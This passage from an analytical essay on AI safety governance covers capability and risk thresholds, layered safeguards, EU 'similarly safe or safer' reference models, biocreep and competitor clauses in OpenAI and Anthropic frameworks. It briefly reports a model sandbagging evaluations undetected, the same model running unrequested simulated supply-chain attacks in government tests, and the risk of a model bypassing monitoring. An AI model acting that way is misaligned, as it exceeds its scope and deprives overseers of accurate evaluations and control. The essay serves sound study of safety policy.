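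The bar also differs from the capability thresholds in the Preparedness Framework, whose three areas don't include staying within scope. Astra went on sale despite crossing a capability threshold, but its successor failed a test of behaviour and wasn't sold. One likely reason is that OpenAI can use access rules to keep a dangerous skill from most customers, but those rules help less when a model ignores its instructions, because that affects everyone who uses it.

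Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI with taking its duty to limit harm seriously, but objects that a private company shouldn't make the decision. The objection stands even if both decisions were right, because OpenAI set the threshold, ran the tests, judged the results and would have earned the money from a release.

### When tests don't show that a model has crossed

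A test can show that a model is above or below a threshold, or it can be inconclusive. Developers can easily mistake an inconclusive result for evidence that the model is below the threshold. If a model fails to exploit any of 20 flaws, its true success rate on similar flaws could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. It might also succeed on the same flaws with better tools or instructions.

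A model might fail on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging*. Under OpenAI's framework, testers must either use methods that overcome sandbagging or assume a cautious upper limit on what the model can do. This rule addresses a practical problem. When OpenAI told the model Astra to underperform in evaluations, it was able to do so undetected.

A successful attack is often better evidence about a model's abilities than a failed one, because a single working attack on a protected browser proves that Astra can carry out such an attack, while any number of failures leaves the question open. But one success doesn't settle whether a model has crossed a threshold. The Critical level refers to "many" well-protected critical systems, while the expert tests that OpenAI described covered a browser and an operating system. OpenAI had to judge whether its evidence as a whole was enough.

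A developer also needs a rule for when it can't tell whether a model has reached a threshold. When OpenAI couldn't rule out that Astra was Critical, it began monitoring all use of the model with tools, more than three weeks before it reached a firm conclusion. In an earlier post on cyber resilience, OpenAI described planning as though each new model could reach High. This approach puts the burden of proof on the claim that a model is below the threshold. It will sometimes impose safeguards on a model that doesn't need them, but that is usually a smaller mistake than omitting them from a model that does.

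### Adding up separate risks

Suppose a developer identifies ten kinds of disaster and accepts a 1% chance of each. If the ten are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6%. Each risk is within its limit, but the total is nearly ten times that limit. If the risks aren't independent, the total can be anywhere from 1%, if all ten disasters would happen together, to 10%, if no two could happen together. To guarantee a total of at most 1%, the developer would need limits averaging no more than 0.1%.

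With separate limits, the result also depends on how the developer divides the risks. A 1.8% risk of a cyber disaster exceeds a 1% limit, but if the developer splits it into attacks on power grids and attacks on banks, at 0.9% each, both are within the limit. Koessler and colleagues note that thresholds should be stricter when each covers fewer ways for harm to occur.

US rocket regulators used to set a separate risk limit of 30 in a million for each of three launch dangers: debris, toxic gas and the blast. They replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together. The total risk allowed stayed about the same, but the change affects which launches pass. A launch with risks of 60, 10 and 10 in a million fails the old rule and passes the new one. Its total risk is 80 in a million, which is lower than the 87 in a million of a launch with 29 for each danger, yet that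 launch passes both rules.

The total risk also depends on the time period and the number of developers. A 1% risk every year comes to about 9.6% over ten years. If twelve developers each add an independent 1% risk, the total is about 11%, even though each developer is within its limit.

AI risks may also make one another worse. OpenAI warns that a model with strong cyber skills and the ability to act for long periods without direction might bypass the monitoring that protects against all the other risks. A developer that checks each area separately could miss this. The EU Code's requirement to judge the overall risk as well as each separate risk is therefore useful, though the developer still has to decide how to combine the separate judgments.

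### The model and its safeguards together

A limit on a model's capability doesn't show whether its safeguards are good enough. On OpenAI's tests with cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and Sol refused 59%, so an attacker would succeed about five times as often with Sol (41% versus 8.5%). But Astra is also more capable at hacking. If each successful misuse of Astra did ten times as much damage as one of Sol, the expected damage from Astra would be about twice as high, with refusals as the only safeguard.

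OpenAI therefore adds other layers, including classifiers that look for signs of misuse. If a classifier stops 90% of the requests that Astra fails to refuse, only 0.85% get through. But an attacker who can make 100 independent attempts still has a 57% chance of at least one success, so the developer also has to detect and block people who keep trying.

The layers may not fail independently. If the company puts a filter that stops 90% of harmful requests in front of A, it might expect A's harmful-compliance rate to fall from 4% to 0.4%. But the true rate could be anywhere from 0% to 4%, depending on how many of the requests that fool the model also get past the filter, so the company would have to test the two together to find out.

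The UK's AI Security Institute tested Astra and Sol with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. Astra carried out unrequested simulated supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). This is good evidence against relying on the model's own restraint, especially since Astra never exceeded its scope in OpenAI's own test. It doesn't show how often the product would do the same with its classifiers on. The rate without classifiers still matters because a thief who copies the model won't copy the classifiers, which run on OpenAI's servers. That is one reason capability thresholds also come with requirements for strong security.

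Developers also have to decide how much evidence they need that safeguards work. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, supports the direction of the safeguards against misuse but says it is very unclear what level of assurance would be enough. A developer could agree with every capability threshold in the framework and still not know when it may release a model that crosses one.

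### Should developers put a number on acceptable risk?

A quantitative risk threshold would give the safeguards a target. Koessler and colleagues argue that such a threshold addresses harm to society directly and lets developers find their own ways to reduce risk as technology changes. They add that it allows different dangers to be compared. For example, a developer that accepts a 1% chance of a deadly cyber attack but only a 0.01% chance of an equally deadly biological attack could probably save more lives by moving some effort to cybersecurity. They also argue that a developer that sets the threshold in advance can't wait for a risk estimate and then decide what level of risk is acceptable.

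The main objection is that the estimates are too uncertain. There have been few incidents to learn from, and developers and governments each hold only part of the relevant information. Developers also have an incentive to estimate low. Koessler and colleagues suggest that outside assessors could reduce this bias, particularly if each estimates a single step towards a disaster without knowing the overall result.

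Choosing a numerical risk threshold is also difficult. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, the acceptable likelihood in other industries and countries ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion per year. But a developer that sets no such threshold still accepts some level of risk whenever it releases a model.

They propose a compromise, in which risk thresholds help to set capability thresholds and developers rely mainly on the capability thresholds for their decisions. It works in three steps:

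1. The developer or a regulator decides how much risk is acceptable.
2. Experts describe the ways in which a model could lead to harm, and how likely each one is.
3. The developer works out at what level of capability the risk would become unacceptable, and which safeguards would bring it back within the limit.

Suppose a regulator allows a model to add at most 0.1 percentage points a year to the chance of a mass-casualty attack. Experts expect 20 groups a year to try to use the model to carry out such an attack, and estimate that a model at a certain skill level would raise each group's chance of success by 0.02 points. Without safeguards, that model would add about 0.4 points a year, four times the limit. The capability threshold therefore belongs at a lower skill level, where each group's chance rises by 0.005 points. A model at the higher level needs safeguards that stop at least three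 quarters of the attempts.

In the same example, if the experts' two figures could each be four times too high or too low, the model might add between 0.025 and about 6 points. That range is too wide for a strict rule, and Koessler and colleagues recommend that such estimates inform decisions but not determine them.

The compromise doesn't remove the uncertainty, because a bad estimate will produce a bad capability threshold. But the developer can make the estimate, and outsiders can criticise it, before a model is finished and ready for release. The compromise also corrects a fault in thresholds based only on what a model *could* do, which can be too strict because they don't account for how unlikely the harm may be.

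### How specific the published thresholds are

Developers have rarely stated how much risk they accept. Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve published frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The totals ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A developer that adopted the best practice among the twelve for each criterion would score 51%.

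All twelve frameworks scored below 25% on defining the risk they would tolerate. Many thresholds used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. OpenAI's framework defines severity more specifically, in deaths and dollars, but doesn't state what probability of such harm would be low enough. Many frameworks also used phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development, so Stelling and colleagues found it hard to predict what a company would do, or to tell afterwards whether it had kept its word.

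The totals warrant some caution because the criteria follow a risk-management framework that some of the same researchers helped write, and the scoring involved subjective judgement. The scores also measure written commitments, so a careless developer with a precise document would score higher than a careful one with a vague document. The assessment is from 2025, before Anthropic rewrote its policy and before OpenAI announced, in August 2026, that it would revise its own.

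## Accepting a model because it is no worse than an accepted one

Most new models replace an older version, and a company may not want to repeat its whole review each time. Suppose the company raised its cost limit to $60 and has used B for a year. When B's provider releases a new version, the managers might reason as follows:

1. B is acceptable.
2. The new version is no worse than B.
3. So the new version is acceptable.

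B is then the *reference model*. If "acceptable" means meeting fixed limits, and "no worse" means at least as good on every criterion that has a limit, the argument is valid, because the new version meets every limit that B meets. The argument can work even when the managers disagree about the limits. One may want harmful compliance below 2% and another below 3%, but both accept B, whose rate is 1.0%, so both should accept a new version that is no worse.

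### What the argument needs

The argument supports accepting the new version only if accepting B was justified. If the company tested B with requests for insults but never with requests for help with fraud, comparing the two versions on the same test won't show whether the new one helps with fraud. A year without complaints is weak evidence that B is acceptable, because victims of fraud rarely learn which model the fraudster used. B may also stop being acceptable, for example if someone publishes a jailbreak that works on both versions. The new version would still be no worse than B, but that might no longer be a reason to accept it.

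The comparison also has to cover everything that made B acceptable, including things the company never measured because B couldn't do them. For example, a rate of 1.0% was tolerable partly because B couldn't break into well-protected computers, although no column of the table recorded that.

The use has to stay the same as well. A rate of 1.0% may be fine for a model that answers customers' questions, but much too high for one that can move money between their accounts. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, earlier safety reports may no longer apply if customers are allowed to fine-tune a model, or if its weights are published so that anyone can run it. The framework also contains a simple reference rule. If OpenAI fine-tunes or compresses a model that it has found to be below the High threshold, the result ordinarily needs no extra safety measures, unless there is reason to believe that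 its capability has risen significantly.

Finally, the comparison must be precise enough to show that the new model is no worse, and finding no significant difference doesn't show that. In a test of 400 harmful requests, B might comply with 4 and its successor with 8. The difference isn't statistically significant, but the successor may still be twice as likely to comply.

To show that the successor is no worse, the company has to rule out an increase large enough to matter. If it tolerates an increase of up to 0.5 percentage points and both models' true rate is 1.0%, it has to test each model on about 4,900 harmful requests to have an 80% chance of ruling out a larger increase at 95% confidence. In practice the company has to allow some tolerance, because with none, a successor exactly as safe as the current model would pass only 5% of the time, however large the test.

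### The EU's rule for "similarly safe or safer" models

The EU's Code of Practice uses a reference model to reduce a developer's duties. The Code is voluntary, but according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, developers that sign it can use it to show they comply with the AI Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed.

The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) applies the rule separately to each *systemic risk*, meaning a large-scale danger from the most advanced models, such as cyber attacks. A model can be a *safe reference model* for a risk if it meets three conditions:

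1. It went on the market before the chapter's publication in July 2025. Alternatively, it has been through the Code's full risk assessment with an acceptable result, and the EU's AI Office has received a report on it.
2. The developer relying on it knows enough about its design, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards, and about the tools and access it has.
3. There are no other reasonable grounds to think that its systemic risks are unacceptable.

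A new model counts as *similarly safe or safer* for that risk if it meets three more:

1. After looking for risks, the developer foresees no materially different way in which the new model could lead to the harm.
2. On relevant, up-to-date, lightweight benchmarks, all of the new model's scores are lower than or equal to the reference model's, within a negligible margin of error. The developer may ignore minor gains in capability that don't materially increase the risk.
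3. The developer knows of no difference between the models that could foreseeably increase the risk materially, and has no other reasonable grounds to think that the risk is materially higher.

Lower scores count as safer because the second condition covers capabilities that could cause harm. The developer must also leave a safety margin for measurement error and missing information. If the reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or complete all the steps it skipped.

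A model that meets these conditions frees its developer from several duties.

| Duty that falls away | When |
|---|---|
| Having independent outsiders evaluate the model | For each risk on which it is similarly safe or safer |
| Giving independent evaluators free access to the model after release | For each risk on which it is similarly safe or safer |
| Updating the report on a leading model at least every six months | If it is similarly safe or safer on every identified risk |
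| Publishing a summary of the model's report, where the Code would require one | If the model is similarly safe or safer |
| Publishing a summary of the developer's safety framework, where the Code would require one | If all the developer's models are similarly safe or safer |

In return, the developer must explain in its report to the AI Office how the two models meet the conditions. It must still evaluate the new model, decide whether the risks are acceptable and monitor the model after release. So the Code is more cautious than the company's argument about B, as it doesn't let a developer infer that a model is acceptable just because it resembles an accepted one. The comparison mainly reduces scrutiny by outside evaluators, but they are the people most likely to notice that a developer has compared the wrong things.

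The first condition for reference models has a gap, because a model from before July 2025 can qualify without having gone through the Code's assessment, as long as there are no reasonable grounds to doubt its safety. The benchmark condition limits this problem by allowing a new model to use an older one as a reference only if the new model is hardly more capable in the relevant respects.

### Is the benchmark condition a dominance test?

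The benchmark condition resembles dominance because it has to hold on every benchmark. A new model that scores clearly higher on finding security flaws fails the condition, even if it scores lower on planning attacks. Unlike dominance, the condition doesn't require the new model to be better on any benchmark, so an exact copy of the accepted model passes.

The allowances weaken the condition further. A model can pass even if it scores slightly higher than its reference on every benchmark, as long as the increases are negligible or don't materially raise the risk. The reference model would then dominate the new one on those benchmarks. The condition is best described as "at least as safe on every benchmark, within a tolerance". The other two conditions are meant to catch what the benchmarks miss.

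The rule is also easier to use for smaller, cheaper versions of an existing model than for a new flagship model. Many dangerous skills are useful too, so a new flagship will often score higher than its predecessor on cyber benchmarks.

It is less clear whether a model cleared by comparison may become a reference. The Code (Samwald and colleagues) requires a newer reference model to have completed the full assessment. It also describes similarly safe models as having "exempted and/or reduced parts" of that assessment, which suggests that such a model can't become a reference until its developer has done the missing parts. But the Code doesn't state this directly, and a developer could argue that the exemptions are part of the assessment, so a model that properly qualified for them has completed it.

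The stricter reading seems better, because it requires every comparison to be with a model that had the full assessment. On the looser reading, each model in a series could be accepted by comparison with the one before, and the differences allowed at each step could add up. The requirement to judge each model's risks acceptable would still apply, but outsiders might not have evaluated any model since the first.

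### Small tolerances add up

The company's own rule has this problem if it compares each new version with the one it replaces. Suppose the rule allows harmful compliance to rise by up to 0.5 points per release, and each release raises it by the full 0.5 points.

| Release | Compared with the previous release (%) | Compared with B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| B | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| First successor | 1.5 | 1.5 |
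| Second | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Third | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Fourth | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| Fifth | 3.5 | 1.5 |

Under the first rule, the fifth successor is above the company's 3% limit, even though each successor counted as "no worse" than the model before it. If the company instead compares every release with B, no release can exceed 1.5%. The earlier chain from A to C to F involved large trade-offs between criteria, but this decline can occur with only one criterion and a tolerance.

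The same problem arose earlier, when the company treated success rates within ten points of each other as equal. The mathematical psychologist R. Duncan Luce described orders of this kind in 1956 and called them *semiorders*. If h(x) is the harmful-compliance rate of model x in per cent, the company's version is

x is worse than y if h(x) > h(y) + 0.5.

A chain of acceptances is valid only if "no worse than" is transitive, and here it isn't. "Worse than" is transitive, because if x is more than 0.5 points above y, and y is more than 0.5 points above z, then x is more than a full point above z.

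Comparing two models with a third can reveal a difference that doesn't count when they are compared directly. B at 1.0% and its first successor at 1.5% count as equally safe. But the second successor, at 2.0%, counts as worse than B but no worse than the first successor, so B and the first successor can't be equally safe. The company can learn this only if it keeps testing B.

Medical researchers call the same kind of decline *biocreep*. A non-inferiority trial tests whether a new drug is at most a set margin worse than an existing one. Researchers run such trials when giving patients a placebo would be unethical, and the new drug may be worth having because it is cheaper or has milder side effects. Suppose a placebo cures 40% of patients, the original drug cures 60%, and the margin is 10 points. A second drug that cures 50% can pass against the original, and a third that cures 40%, the same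 as the placebo, can then pass against the second.

The table shows the worst case. In simulations published in 2010, Everson-Stewart and Emerson found that biocreep was rare unless the effect of the comparison drug changed from one trial to the next. New drugs are often better than old ones, and a trial usually rejects a drug that is worse by the full margin. AI models may drift less than the table suggests for the same reasons. But a model's measured safety can also change as people invent new jailbreaks. If B's 1.0% comes from last year's attacks, the company should test B again with this year's rather than compare new results with the old figure.

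The usual remedies for biocreep carry over fairly well:

- *Keep a fixed reference.* Researchers compare new drugs with one that has proved itself against a placebo, rather than with the latest drug to pass. The company can keep B as its reference.
- *Limit the total loss.* Researchers often set the margin so that a new drug must keep a certain share, such as half, of the original drug's advantage over a placebo. The company can set one allowance for all releases together.
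- *Keep an absolute test.* Where it is ethical, a trial can include a placebo group. The company can check every release against its 3% limit.

The company will eventually have to replace B as the fixed reference, because the provider may withdraw B or the company may start using models for tasks that B can't do. It then has to give another model a full review before making it the reference. It should still keep the absolute limit, since a series of new references could drift just as a series of releases could.

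### A lower rate can come with more harm

Even a successor that is clearly safer per request can cause more harm in total. Suppose customers send B a million requests a month, of which 1%, or 10,000, are harmful. B complies with 1% of the harmful requests, producing 100 harmful answers a month. The company then replaces B with a model that complies with only 0.5% of harmful requests, but use grows fivefold, perhaps because the new model is cheaper. The new model receives 50,000 harmful requests a month and produces 250 harmful answers.

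| Model | Harmful requests a month | Harmful-compliance rate (%) | Harmful answers a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 10,000 | 1.0 | 100 |
| Successor | 50,000 | 0.5 | 250 |

The rate has halved, but total harm is 2.5 times as high, assuming the harmful answers are equally harmful on average. Halving the rate keeps total harm from rising only if use no more than doubles. To keep to 100 harmful answers a month at the new level of use, the company would need a rate of 0.2%.

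The EU Code lists the number of users as a possible source of systemic risk and notes that some risks grow with a model's reach. But its benchmark condition compares only scores. A developer that expects its new model to have far more users than the reference model must account for this elsewhere, for example when considering whether there are other grounds to think the risk is higher.

Harm through one company's product can rise while total harm falls. If the 40,000 extra harmful requests would otherwise have gone to A, which complies with 4.0% of them, A would have given 1,600 harmful answers, whereas the successor gives 200. Five times as much use also brings more benefit, which may justify some extra harm. But to rely on that, the company has to weigh the benefit against the harm, and showing that the successor is no worse than B is no longer enough.

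### When competitors set the baseline

A *marginal-risk* argument is about how much risk a release adds to the existing risk. Unlike the argument about B, it doesn't require the existing situation to be acceptable. The EU Code contains a narrow example. It normally requires developers to protect a model against theft, but it exempts any model that is less capable than at least one model anyone can download. A thief would gain little by stealing an exempt model, even if the downloadable one should not have been released.

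OpenAI's Preparedness Framework applies the idea to competitors. If another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires in that area. It must first rigorously confirm what has happened, and then meet three conditions:

1. It judges that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
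2. It says publicly that it is making the change.
3. It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

The clause allows OpenAI to weaken its safeguards but not to remove them. It is therefore narrower than Fortune's April 2025 summary suggests, which described a willingness to consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. But the framework also lets OpenAI's safety advisers consider the risk from other developers' models when they make ordinary judgements about whether safeguards are sufficient, and the three conditions don't apply to those judgements. These rules may soon change, because OpenAI is revising the framework, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

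There is a good case for counting only added risk. If criminals can already get the same help from an unprotected model, strict filters on a second model prevent few crimes but still block legitimate users. The developer might prevent more harm by spending the money on detecting attacks, or on preventing harms that no other model would help cause. The case is strongest when the other model is just as capable, easy to get and impossible to recall. It is much weaker if the other model's developer could soon fix or withdraw it. OpenAI's clause doesn't require safeguards to be restored if that happens, whereas the EU Code requires action within six months when a reference model loses its status.

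The main objection is that each developer can cite the others' models to justify releasing its own. Suppose two developers release models that would help with the same attack. Each can truthfully say that its release made little difference because attackers could have used the other model, but attackers would have had neither model if both developers had held back.

Small additions to risk can accumulate across an industry, as they do across releases. If the yearly chance of a disaster is 1% and each of ten releases raises the existing risk by a tenth, the chance ends up at about 2.6%, even though each release's addition looks small compared with the risk already there.

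OpenAI's third condition gives some protection. If every developer followed it, the least protective one could never use the clause, because it would have no competitor with weaker safeguards to cite. The others could lower their safeguards only to just above its level, but the least careful developer would still determine the minimum for everyone. It can also be hard to establish which developer is "more protective" when one has better filters and the other has stricter access rules. And equal safeguards don't mean equal risk if one model is more capable.

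A developer that has signed the EU Code would find it hard to use a competitor's model as a safe reference model, because competitors rarely share enough information. The developer would need to know enough about the model's design and safeguards, and the Code presumes this only for the developer's own models and for those on which it has all the information needed for a full assessment, including the weights.

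Anthropic makes a different argument about competitors in version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which explains that the earlier policy promised to reduce the risk from the company's own models to an acceptable level regardless of what others did. Anthropic now argues that if one developer paused while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. It therefore claims that holding back alone could increase the total risk, not that its own models add little. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis, also identifies this collective action problem as the main justification for the change.

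The policy therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what others do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic has also committed to meeting the stricter industry standard when it is confident that the other relevant developers are meeting it. It starts from a lower standard and promises more if its competitors are careful, whereas OpenAI's clause allows a reduction from a higher standard if a competitor is careless. Anthropic's approach gives developers a reason to cooperate, but the stricter standard does not take effect until enough of them do.

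The post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the person who led the rewrite, points out that earlier versions already allowed Anthropic to revise key commitments if other developers didn't keep similar ones. It accepts that people could easily have thought otherwise, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. A promise that depends on what competitors do is easier to judge if the developer says so from the start.

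Anthropic's argument also assumes that the developer that carries on is more careful than those it is trying to keep up with, though each developer may believe this about itself. Anthropic writes that the situation it fears has not yet arisen, so the policy is based on a forecast, and outsiders can't yet check whether the reasoning was right.

Both companies use fixed references in parts of their policies. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* uses the tools available in 2021 as the baseline for measuring how much a model helps novices make biological or chemical weapons. For its novel weapons threshold, Anthropic suggests a comparison with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023, and it promises filters at least as robust as its first version. These baselines keep a dangerous capability from seeming normal just because every recent model has it, but they don't prevent a developer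 from relaxing its safeguards after a model has crossed the threshold, which is when the competitor clauses apply.
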